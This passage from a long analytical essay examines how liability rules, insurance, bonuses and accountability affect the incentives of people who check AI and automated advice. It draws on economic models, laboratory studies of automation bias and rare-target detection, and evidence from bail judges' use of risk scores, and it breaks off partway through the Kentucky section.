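Shavell's list of remedies includes extending liability to someone who has assets and can control what the injurer does, as an employer often can. If the chemical company owns more than $10 million and is strictly liable, each check saves it $8, so it should be willing to spend up to $8 on one. It also sets the engineer's workload and buys her tools. A company with only $200,000 has no more incentive than the engineer, which is one reason courts sometimes make shareholders or a parent company pay.

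In theory, it may not matter whether the law fines a firm or its employee. Kathleen Segerson and Tom Tietenberg showed in 1992 that the two can shift a penalty between them through wages, so fining either one can produce the same level of care. This works only if whoever ends up with the penalty can pay it. The engineer can't pay it, so the law has to fine the company first.

The company then has an incentive to prevent accidents, but it doesn't read the valve settings itself. It can't simply make the engineer pay for an accident, because a check would again be worth only 16 cents to her. If her job is worth $100,000 more to her than her next best option, threatening to dismiss her after an explosion adds 8 cents to the value of a check. At this error rate, any reward or punishment that depends on a real accident is too unlikely to motivate her to check.

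The company can reward something that happens more often. Seeded errors would cost it about $2 a recommendation on average if the engineer responded as the effort model predicts, well below the $8 that a check is worth. The company could also record whether she opened the relevant readings, or give her fewer settings to approve. A court can do none of this because it gets involved only after the explosion. I think this is the best economic argument for suing the company and leaving it to manage the engineer.

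A liable employer may still put its own interests ahead of society's. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) models a platform that decides how many doctors to employ and how much liability they bear. Above a threshold share of liability, doctors stop relying on the AI and diagnose independently. The threshold is lower when errors do more damage and higher when independent diagnosis takes more effort. The platform does best by setting the share below the threshold, so that doctors can bear some liability and still rely on the AI. In the model, hiring more doctors and giving them more liability are substitutes. The gap between what suits the platform and what suits society widens as errors become more serious.

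### The operator or the developer

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) compares making the developer pay for an AI's mistake with making the operator pay. The operator is whoever decides with the AI's help. The paper treats a firm and its staff as one person, so it doesn't address how an employer can motivate the engineer.

The operator chooses between a safe option, worth nothing, and a risky one that brings him a gain but may harm other people. If others are harmed, his reputation suffers regardless of who pays the damages. The AI advises him whether to go ahead. Its advice is always correct when it is working from sound information, but only half the time when it hallucinates. The operator can check advice to go ahead, which takes time or money and exposes some hallucinations but not all. The developer sets the AI's price and can invest in making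 it more reliable than the publicly known baseline, but the operator can't see whether the developer has done so.

The paper's results are easier to follow if its illustrative numbers stand for thousands of dollars. The risky option is worth $4,000 to the operator. It has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case it does $20,000 of harm to others and $4,000 of damage to his reputation. A check costs $200 and exposes 80 per cent of hallucinations.

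Under operator liability, the operator pays for all the harm, so his best choices are also the best ones for society. If the AI is free of hallucinations less than about 14 per cent of the time, he ignores it and takes the safe option. Between 14 and 89 per cent, he checks favourable advice before acting on it. Above 89 per cent, he acts without checking, because hallucinations are too rare to justify the $200 cost of a check.

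Under developer liability, the developer pays the damages whenever the operator followed favourable advice. With these numbers, the operator never checks, however unreliable the AI is, because he risks only his reputation. The developer, however, invests in improving the AI until a further improvement would cost more than it saves in damages. When the operator is liable, the developer invests nothing beyond the baseline, because customers can't see the improvement and won't pay for it.

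Operator liability can therefore be better only where it leads to worthwhile checks. In the illustration, it is better when the baseline reliability is between roughly 14 and 65 per cent, and developer liability is better above that. Between 65 and 89 per cent, a liable operator would still check, but the better AI under developer liability is worth more than his checks. The 65 per cent figure depends on invented costs and is weak evidence about any real system, but De Chiara and colleagues always find developer liability better once the baseline is good enough. Developer liability is also better for activities safe enough to undertake without advice, since the operator would accept favourable advice unchecked under either rule.

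Much of this depends on the developer's investment being hidden. If everyone could see how accurate the AI was, customers would pay more for a better one, and making operators liable would lead developers to invest the right amount and operators to do the right amount of checking. So trustworthy public testing would strengthen the case for operator liability.

Good human checkers can also weaken developers' incentive to make AI reliable. If the developer is liable but operators check anyway to protect their reputations, a check that exposes 80 per cent of hallucinations cuts the developer's return on extra reliability to a fifth of what it would be without the check. De Chiara and colleagues show that better checking can lead the developer to choose an AI that is less reliable than is efficient.

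A natural compromise is to make the operator liable if he didn't check and the developer liable if he did. This restores the developer's incentive, but it can produce perfunctory oversight. Suppose a court can verify that the operator ran a check but not what he found. With the illustrative numbers, he keeps checking until the AI is about 95 per cent reliable, whereas a fully liable operator would stop at a lower level of reliability. But he goes ahead even when the check exposes a hallucination, so the $200 he spends on it buys only a legal defence.

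### Does developer liability discourage adoption?

De Chiara and colleagues also argue that developer liability can make an operator less willing to use AI. Suppose a mistake would badly damage the operator's reputation. He foresees that if the developer pays the damages, he won't bother to check the AI's output, so he takes the safe option without consulting the AI. If he were liable himself, he would use the AI, knowing that he would check it.

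This doesn't follow from the model, though it could plausibly describe people who don't trust themselves to be careful later. Under developer liability the operator can still check the AI at the same cost, and he has less to lose if he misses something. If using the AI and checking it was worthwhile when he had to pay the damages, it must still be worthwhile when he doesn't. The conditions in the paper's proof can hold only if a check exposes more than 100 per cent of hallucinations, which is impossible.

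A sounder explanation is that developer liability could reduce adoption by raising the price. A developer that must pay for the mistakes of careless customers may charge so much that nobody buys. In the illustration, this happens when the baseline reliability is between about 14 and 23 per cent. If the operator were liable instead, it would buy the AI and check it in that range.

### Users who trust the AI too much

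The models so far assume that the operator knows roughly how reliable the AI is. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) considers a user who overrates it. In this model, a manufacturer sells a prediction about whether a situation is favourable, and the user puts effort into judging whether acting on that prediction would bring any benefit. A doctor, for instance, may rely on an AI to detect a cancer but has to judge for herself whether the patient would benefit from aggressive treatment. The law divides liability for any harm between the manufacturer and the user.

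If the user judges the AI's accuracy correctly, making her fully liable is best. She puts in the right effort, and the manufacturer chooses the right accuracy because she will pay more for an AI that reduces her liability. This agrees with what De Chiara and colleagues find when accuracy is public.

An overseer who overrates the AI expects too few errors and checks its work too little. Moving some liability to the manufacturer can sometimes help because it changes how accurate the manufacturer makes the AI, even though it also reduces the overseer's own stake in catching errors.

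The result depends on how the user's beliefs about the AI's accuracy respond to improvements. If perceived accuracy rises faster than real accuracy, a manufacturer with no liability spends too much on accuracy to exploit the user's enthusiasm. Some liability makes it spend less, and the user may work harder with a less accurate AI. If perceived accuracy rises more slowly than real accuracy, the manufacturer spends too little. Liability pushes it to spend more, but a more accurate AI also makes the user less careful, which raises the manufacturer's costs, so the overall effect is uncertain. This second case seems more relevant to very reliable systems, because perceived accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent and the user's overestimate has to shrink as real accuracy approaches that limit. The model supports sharing liability only under particular conditions.

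### Doctors who choose when to ask

Some professionals can decide whether to consult an AI, and its answer may later become evidence against them. *Artificial Intelligence on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) models a doctor who chooses between a standard treatment and a nonstandard one, such as a higher dose of a cancer drug. It compares current practice, where liability depends on the usual standard of care, with a proposal to use the AI's recommendation as the standard.

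| AI recommends | Doctor chooses | Liable for harm under current practice? | Liable if the AI sets the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | No | No |
| Standard | Nonstandard | Yes | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Standard | No | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | Yes | No |

Under current practice, a doctor who chooses a nonstandard treatment faces less liability if the AI recommended it and more if the AI advised against it.

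Dai and Singh find that the doctor in their model uses the AI in easy cases, where it adds little, and may avoid it in harder ones, where she is unsure. In an easy case, she earns a fee for using it, and it will probably agree with her. If it doesn't, she can ignore it. In a harder case, it is more likely to contradict her, and overruling it would expose her to a larger claim. Dai told Johns Hopkins Medicine, in *Liability Concerns* (2023), that doctors in the model overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them.

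A more accurate AI can make a doctor avoid using it for more patients, because ignoring its recommendation becomes riskier. Letting the AI set the standard of care reduces underuse and overuse for some patients but increases them for others. Paying doctors only when they follow the AI reduces overuse, but it would also give an overseer a reason to agree with a recommendation she doubts.

Mao, Huang and Shen find in *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI* that as the AI becomes more accurate, the best level of liability for doctors either falls steadily or rises first and then falls, depending on how uncertain the standard treatment is.

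### Indemnities and insurance

Contracts can undo any legal allocation of liability. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material its AI generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such an indemnity encourages people to use the product and commits Microsoft to avoiding infringement. It also gives customers less reason to look for copied material, just as developer liability would.

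The effect of insurance depends on whether the insurer can see if the engineer checks. Suppose she approves 44,000 settings a year, with an expected harm of $440,000 a year without checks and $88,000 with them. An insurer that can see whether she checks can offer her company a premium $352,000 lower for checking, and the company will spend the $88,000 that checking costs to get it. If the insurer can't see this, the premium is the same either way, and full insurance removes the company's reason to check. In Shavell's 1986 model, too, compulsory full cover leads to the right level of care when insurers can observe care, and to no care when they can't.

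The engineer would have little reason to buy $10 million of cover. She owns $200,000, so 98 per cent of the premium would pay for losses she would never have borne.

Since January 2026, American insurers have had optional standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a broad definition of generative AI, which covers systems that are trained on data and can create "content or responses". According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), one form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. A second excludes only personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to injury and damage from products and completed work. In July 2026 Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped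 write the forms, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them.

A company that loses its insurance cover has more of its own money at stake. If the insurer never looked at how the company oversaw its AI, losing cover should give the company more reason to take care, at least up to the value of its assets. But its incentives may get worse if the insurer had rewarded good oversight. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) points to cyber insurance, professional cover for technology firms, and directors' and officers' insurance as policies that could fill the gaps left by the exclusions.

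That last kind of policy protects executives personally, and the insurer Berkley introduced a much wider exclusion for it in 2025. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion extends to a company's AI policies and procedures and to a failure to identify AI-generated content from someone else. If her insurer adopts the exclusion, an executive facing a claim over these oversight failures could have to rely on the company's indemnity, and on her own savings if the company can't pay.

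### Deposits and pledges

The law can also require people to show, before they do something dangerous, that they could pay for the harm. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) compares two such requirements, which governments already use for activities such as driving and transporting hazardous waste. A minimum asset rule excludes the people with the weakest incentives to take care, but it doesn't make those who qualify any more careful. It also excludes some people whose activity would do more good than harm, so the best minimum is below the full harm. For the chemical plant, a minimum of $2.5 million would rule out nearly every engineer.

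Compulsory insurance can do better if the insurer observes care. In Shavell's example, someone with $100,000 in assets who might cause $1 million of harm saves an expected $100 by cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points. With $500,000 of cover, the same precaution saves $500 in premiums. If the insurer can't observe care, a minimum asset rule may be better, because insurance leaves the insured with less to lose.

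A deposit paid in advance stops an overseer from spending or hiding the money before a claim arrives, but she can't deposit more than she has, so deposits suit small, frequent penalties better than rare disasters. A bank that plants errors in 2 per cent of its files could take $125 from a reviewer's deposit for each one she misses, instead of paying her a $125 bonus for each one she catches. The bank would have to raise her salary to compensate, as with any fine. Under a performance bond, a surety company pays the victim and then recovers the money from the overseer. She still has money at risk, up to the value of her assets, and the surety has a reason to vet her first.

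Companies sometimes accept extra liability voluntarily. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, argues that this can show clients whether a provider's staff can still catch the AI's mistakes, which clients can't tell from the finished work. A provider with capable staff expects to pay out less often, so it can afford to accept more liability. Bauer, whose firm sells compliance advice, calibrated his model to published figures but didn't test it on actual contracts.

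The pledge has to exceed the client's loss, because the client can't always prove what went wrong. A client who stands to lose $100,000 and can prove the error half the time needs a pledge of $200,000. American courts tend to treat such sums as penalties and refuse to enforce them. English courts may enforce them to protect a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the preservation of human skill as one. He also notes that a client learns nothing from a pledge backed by an insurer who doesn't monitor the provider, while the exclusions of January 2026 mean that some providers can pledge only what they can pay themselves.

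### Drivers and professionals

Legislators have made opposite choices about the liability of people who oversee automated systems. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, prosecutors can't charge the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, over how the car drives, such as by speeding, while an authorised self-driving feature is in control. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and she must take over if the car signals her to and gives her enough time. The company behind the system answers to the regulator for how it drives. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

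The models broadly support making the company pay for a missed error when the car drives reliably. A person who has stopped driving can do little useful checking and probably couldn't pay for a serious crash, while the company can improve the software.

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced as S. 2081 of the U.S. Congress (2025), would give certain AI developers immunity from civil liability and leave liability with professionals. In exchange, developers would have to publish information about their systems. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator said that doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers would keep their duty to verify an AI's output and stand behind their advice. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*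 (2025) lists no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data evaluation* gave the bill's intended starting date as 1 December 2025, but it had not become law by then. Unless Congress passes it first, the bill will lapse in early January 2027.

Professionals are better candidates for liability than drivers. They can examine a recommendation before acting on it, and many carry insurance and have a licence they could lose. But under operator liability, developers have a reason to improve their systems only if customers can recognise the improvement. The bill's disclosure requirement therefore matters as much as the immunity it grants. A developer may be able to satisfy the requirement by describing its training data and evaluation methods, without disclosing how often the AI will be wrong about a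 particular doctor's patients.

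## Laboratory experiments on accountability and bonuses

The models of liability are based on the assumption that an overseer with more to lose will check more carefully. Psychologists have tested a mild version of this assumption since at least the early 1980s by telling some people, picked at random, that they would have to explain their judgments afterwards. In the 1990s they extended these tests to people working with automated aids, and researchers have offered money in more recent experiments with AI advice. Because people are assigned at random, the groups differ only by chance and in what they have at stake. But the stakes experimenters can create are small, usually some embarrassment or a few dollars.

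### Students and airline pilots in simulators

Early work on automated aids grew out of concern about cockpit computers. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka gave 80 students a simplified flying job. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

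Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. Students without it missed 0.2 of the same six unannounced events. Psychologists call a missed event an omission error and a wrong instruction followed a commission error. Students with the aid underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent, so an honest briefing about its error rate wouldn't have made them more careful. They still gave more correct responses overall than students without the aid, 89 against 84.

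In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick added accountability to a similar task. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than students who did not. This is good evidence that expecting to be questioned can get people to check, at least for one session.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had 25 airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But 25 pilots, even split into just two groups, are too few to detect anything smaller than a very large effect, of more than one standard deviation. Pilots who said they had felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation did double-check it more and make fewer errors. Mosier,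 Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, had reported the same pattern among students and pilots.

This second finding is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the feeling of accountability at random. Conscientiousness may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check the instruments, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might change nothing. Or catching the computer in a mistake may make a pilot more willing to say that he felt responsible. The researchers also looked for the pattern after the experiment, and comparing enough questionnaire answers with enough measures of performance will produce some matches by chance.

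The difference between students and pilots could be real, though. Pilots already have a licence to protect and years of training in cross-checking, so an interview with a researcher adds little, whereas the students had nothing else at stake. Most proposals for AI overseers would add to the accountability that professionals already have, so the pilots are the closer comparison.

Accountability may also matter more when the machine is less reliable. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, asked 52 students to tell friend from enemy in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. Each combination of aid and accountability had only about 13 students.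 An aid that is wrong 40 per cent of the time also requires only a small incentive to make checking worthwhile. With the $2 check from the effort model, a stake of $6.25 would be enough.

Dell'Acqua ran an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Those who worked with a better AI spent less time on each job application and judged applicants less accurately than those with a worse one, as his model predicts.

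Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tested accountability without an experimenter in charge of the session. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and Wilkins told the other half that he wasn't collecting data. The groups differed on three of 11 measures, all concerning scores and sharing in the game. They did not differ significantly on his measure of accountability, which was how ready they felt to justify their decisions. Telling people that nobody is recording their results may make them try less hard, so lower effort in the comparison group could explain the differences. Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long such effects last.

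### Answering for the outcome or for the process

A bank that disciplines its loan reviewer whenever a borrower defaults is using outcome accountability, which means judging her by how her decisions turned out. If it instead asks her to explain how she compared the credit file with the AI's recommendation, it is using process accountability, which means judging her by how she made the decision.

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the existing experiments and found a stronger case for process accountability than for outcome accountability. People thought most self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to someone who was well informed, cared about accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask and had not revealed a view. Few overseers answer to such a person. Philip Tetlock later told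 Julie Beck of *The Atlantic* that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes experiments in which people who had to explain their process searched for information more thoroughly, gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less likely to keep putting money into failing investments than people judged on outcomes. One explanation is that people judged on outcomes are told to be accurate but not how, and the added stress makes their thinking more rigid.

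Bart de Langhe and colleagues found in 2011 that outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but helped on tasks that people solve by taking in a whole pattern at once. Checking the debts in a credit file against a model's summary is analytical work, while noticing that a scan looks odd may be closer to recognizing a pattern.

A stake in the outcome can also make people abandon good advice. In 1986 Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen gave people a simple rule for a prediction task in which chance played a large part. The rule was right about 70 per cent of the time. People rewarded for accuracy used the rule less than people who weren't, and got fewer answers right. Patil and colleagues take this study as a sign that outcome accountability can push people to look for better methods, which may be true where a better method exists. But an overseer with a good,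 imperfect AI is often in the same position as the participants. She can see that the AI makes mistakes, and she may try to do better than it in cases where that isn't possible for her.

Patil and colleagues have two doubts about applying the laboratory results to organisations. The first is that people in these experiments usually didn't know what the experimenter would regard as a good process, so they had to think hard enough to satisfy almost anyone. Employees do know what is expected, so if a bank's procedure consists of ticking a box marked "file reviewed", process accountability will produce perfunctory box-ticking. The second is that part of the advantage of process accountability may come from being treated with respect. The process groups typically expected an interview in which somebody would take an interest in their thinking, while some of the outcome groups expected only a bonus.

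An overseer's judgment also depends on whom she answers to. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked people for their views on political questions. Those who knew the opinions of the person they answered to shifted their own views towards them, and those who didn't know thought in a more complex and self-critical way. People who had already committed themselves to a position put their effort into defending it. A reviewer whose manager championed the AI can therefore easily satisfy him by agreeing with him. If she first learns that she must justify her approvals after she has made them, she will probably become better at defending them.

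Professionals behave in a similar way. *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 study, put staff from several advertising agencies through a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Nobody seems to have completed a study comparing process and outcome accountability among people using modern AI advice. A trial at the business school IIMB, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, comes fairly close. Participants forecast demand for a product, with or without an AI tool, and the researchers separately vary how much participants trust the tool and how accountable they are for its errors. The trial is due to run until December 2027.

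### Bonuses for people with AI advice

In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, look at an AI's verdict and then give a final answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on about half. One group expected a flat $5. The other could also earn a bonus, but would lose some of it for each mistake. A mistake cost 80 cents from a possible $2 on half the reviews, and 10 cents from a possible $1 on the other half.

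People with 80 cents at stake were more likely than those on flat pay to switch to the AI's answer when it was right. They were no better at sticking to a correct answer when the AI was wrong, and people with 10 cents at stake were worse. Haduong and Smith call the overall pattern more appropriate reliance. A simpler description is that people with money at stake listened to the AI more, since they changed 16 per cent of their answers after seeing its advice, compared with 12 per cent for the flat-pay group.

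Accuracy was 49 per cent with the bonus and 48 per cent without, no better than chance. These workers could not tell a fake review from a genuine one, so they had no good way to judge the AI, with or without a bonus. In a second experiment, highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict did not help either. The researchers rejected about three-quarters of submissions, for reasons such as failed attention checks, which left 85 people in the main experiment. If the prospect of losing money affects who passes an attention check, the remaining groups are no longer alike.

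Holstein and colleagues proposed paying people extra for independent work and tested the idea on 180 people recruited online. Each had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's label and its confidence, then either accepted the label or moved to another screen to choose one themselves.

The comparison group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second group earned 3p, plus a flat bonus of 3p for each image they solved themselves and got right. A third group also earned 3p, plus a targeted bonus of 6p for solving an image on which the AI had low confidence. Participants in every group could earn at most £1.80 from correct answers.

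| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then entered the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced open reliance on the AI, but some of that reliance was only hidden. Under the flat bonus, a person who agreed with the AI could double her pay by clicking "solve" and entering its label herself. Several participants wrote that they did this. The 45 per cent figure probably overstates how often it happened, because somebody who solves an easy image without copying will also reach the AI's answer.

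The changes in accuracy are much less certain than the paper suggests. Holstein and colleagues report both as highly significant, yet each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, a difference of that size gives a t statistic of roughly 0.5, and the usual minimum for significance is about 2. To reach the 6.0 they report for the flat bonus, the study would have needed about 7,000 people in each group. Their method of weighting participants probably inflated the statistics, because it seems to treat the sample as far larger than it is. The fall in reliance is large enough to remain significant after correcting for this.

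The most encouraging result was for images on which people tend to outperform the AI, where accuracy was 50 per cent without a bonus, 48 per cent with the flat bonus and 57 per cent with the targeted one. A well-aimed bonus should produce this kind of improvement, though by the same arithmetic it could still be due to chance. The targeted bonus also slowed people down, so they completed about 7 per cent fewer images than the comparison group and gave slightly fewer correct answers in total. A bank that used such a bonus and had to review every file would therefore need more reviewers.

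### Catching more errors or objecting more often

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at spotting them or by objecting more readily. Suppose 20 of a bank's 1,000 loan recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer catches 10 of them but also overrides 20 good ones. The bank then threatens to dismiss her for missed errors, and she catches 15 of the 20.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from radar engineering, separates the two explanations. Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that she overrides and F the share of correct ones that she overrides. Her ability to tell them apart is

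d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Her threshold is the amount of suspicion she needs before she objects. Lowering it raises both H and F and leaves d′ unchanged.

| | Errors caught, of 20 | Needless overrides, of 980 | d′ | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the threat | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 30 |
| After, if only her threshold fell | 15 | 85 | 2.0 | 90 |
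| After, if she sees errors better | 15 | 20 | 2.7 | 25 |

If the bank counts only missed errors, it can't tell the last two rows apart. An applicant with a sound loan application certainly could.

Experiments on AI advice often find a change in how readily people follow it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting AI advice. The share of cases in which people followed good advice or rejected bad advice rose from 61.8 per cent with the plainest version to 66.9 per cent with the fullest. This share rose because people followed the AI more often; they got no better at telling good advice from bad. Across the experiment, people overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of cases, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Paying these people to override the AI more often would probably have made their decisions worse.

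Public blame can also push the threshold in opposite directions. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, recall that American intelligence agencies were blamed first for failing to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then for reporting weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have. An analyst who lowers her threshold to avoid blame for missing a threat risks blame for a false alarm.

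### Rare targets and the limits of attention

A good AI rarely makes errors, and people are bad at finding rare things. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

Wolfe and colleagues traced most of this to the threshold in 2007. As targets became rarer, people required more evidence before reporting one, so misses rose and false alarms fell. Signal detection theory shows why this can be sensible. Let K_M be what a missed error costs the overseer and K_F what a false alarm costs her. If her evidence is L times as likely when there is an error as when there isn't, then she should object when

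L ≥ ((1 − p)/p) × (K_F/K_M).

If a miss and a false alarm cost her the same and half of all cases contain an error, she should object as soon as the evidence is any likelier with an error than without. If only one case in a hundred contains an error, she should wait until the evidence is 99 times likelier with an error than without. To keep her objecting at the original threshold, the bank would have to make a miss cost her 99 times as much as a false alarm. The required stake again grows as errors become rarer, even if looking takes no effort.

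People respond to payoffs in this way. In 2009, Vidhya Navalpakkam, Christof Koch and Pietro Perona varied how rare targets were and how large the rewards were for finding them. Larger rewards restored detection of rare targets, and a model in which people maximise their expected reward predicted the results well. So money can move a threshold with some precision. If a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, a lower threshold may be all the bank needs.

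A bonus can also encourage people to search for longer. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert found in 2010 that people searching for rare targets give up sooner and require more evidence before reporting one. Someone with a reason to keep looking can find errors she would otherwise have missed, without becoming quicker to object. A bonus can't do much for someone who looks straight at an error and doesn't recognise it. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff showed in 2007 that many misses came from people pressing "no" out of habit, and that letting them correct their last answer removed the effect of rarity in their task. An undo button costs less than a bonus, though later experiments with harder images found that people still missed some rare targets.

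Attention also fades with time. Norman Mackworth showed in the 1940s that people watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. In 2014, Michael Esterman and colleagues paid people for good performance on a tedious task with a continuous stream of photographs. Payment improved performance, but it still declined over the session. In 2016 they found that the prospect of a larger reward could reduce the decline. Incentives can therefore improve attention somewhat, though these sessions were much shorter than a working day.

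Real stakes do not cancel the effect of rarity either. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a laboratory session in which half had cancer, they missed 12 per cent. They did worse in the clinic even though they believed that a patient's health and their own reputation depended on the answer. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since a clinic also differs from a laboratory in other ways, such as interruptions, but the higher stakes were clearly not enough to close it.

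### Planted threats at airports

Threat image projection, the airports' version of seeded errors, combines more frequent targets, instant feedback and, in Europe, compulsory retraining for low scorers. Airports apply these together, so researchers can't tell from their records how much the retraining penalty contributes.

Laboratory work suggests that more frequent targets and feedback could substantially improve detection without financial incentives. In their 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to get people to lower their threshold for reporting rare targets. Most failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback after each image worked. People kept the lower threshold through longer stretches with rare targets and no feedback. An employer who seeds errors among an AI's outputs could expect some of this benefit without tying any money to whether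 reviewers catch them.

If an airport judges screeners only by how many planted threats they catch, a worried screener can protect herself by sending more bags for a hand search. Her score rises and passengers wait longer, but she is no better at recognising a bomb. The airport can detect this by also counting the harmless bags she stops.

A good score on planted images doesn't guarantee that a checkpoint works. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although American airports had used threat image projection for years. Those tests don't measure how well screeners read X-rays, because they covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, which planted images can't test.

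### Small payments and real careers

Participants in these experiments risked at most an awkward interview or the loss of a couple of dollars. The stakes in a lawsuit or the loss of a licence are thousands of times larger, but either is unlikely and may come years later, whereas an experimenter's interview comes the same afternoon. It isn't obvious which has more influence on how someone handles a case, so the laboratory results could understate or overstate the effect of a threat to someone's career.

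The AI systems in these studies also erred much more often than the ones that are hard to oversee. Holstein's 180 participants saw at most 5,400 images in total. If the AI had erred once in 1,000 cases, they would have encountered about five errors, too few to measure whether a bonus helped anyone catch them. Researchers therefore test incentives on AI systems that fail often, where the effort model predicts that a small stake is enough to motivate effort.

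Online participants with something at stake also have few options except trying harder or gaming the bonus. Unlike them, an overseer who fears a lawsuit can ask a colleague to countersign, refuse difficult cases, keep a mistake out of the records or resign.

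## Bail judges and the blame for ignoring a risk score

An overseer who fears blame can also protect herself by following the machine's output. Some of the best evidence comes from American bail judges, because many receive a computed risk score before each decision and answer to voters or the press for the results. These scores are simple statistics, not current AI models. Kentucky's came from a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, and an official could add up the answers by hand.

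### A visible error and an invisible one

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can await trial at home, and on what conditions. By law, the judge is supposed to set the lightest conditions that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe. Judges often set money bail, a sum the defendant must post to get out, and they usually decide within minutes. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. He couldn't pay his $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

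A judge can release someone who then commits a crime or misses his court date, or she can jail someone who would have done neither. The first error may make the news, but nobody can observe the second, because a jailed defendant can't show how he would have behaved if released. The loan reviewer's wrongful refusals stay hidden for the same reason. Doctors who order needless tests to avoid malpractice claims are responding to a similar imbalance.

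American judges are immune from damages claims over their rulings, so a bail judge's stake is her reputation and, in many states, her re-election.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a Kentucky reform that changed the advice judges received but not how the state calculated risk. The state's checklist gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. An official told the judge the risk level, but not the points, over the phone. From 8 June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

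About 90 per cent of cases were in the low and moderate groups, but before the reform judges had waived money bail in only about a third of those cases. The legislature was therefore asking judges to be much more lenient than they had been.

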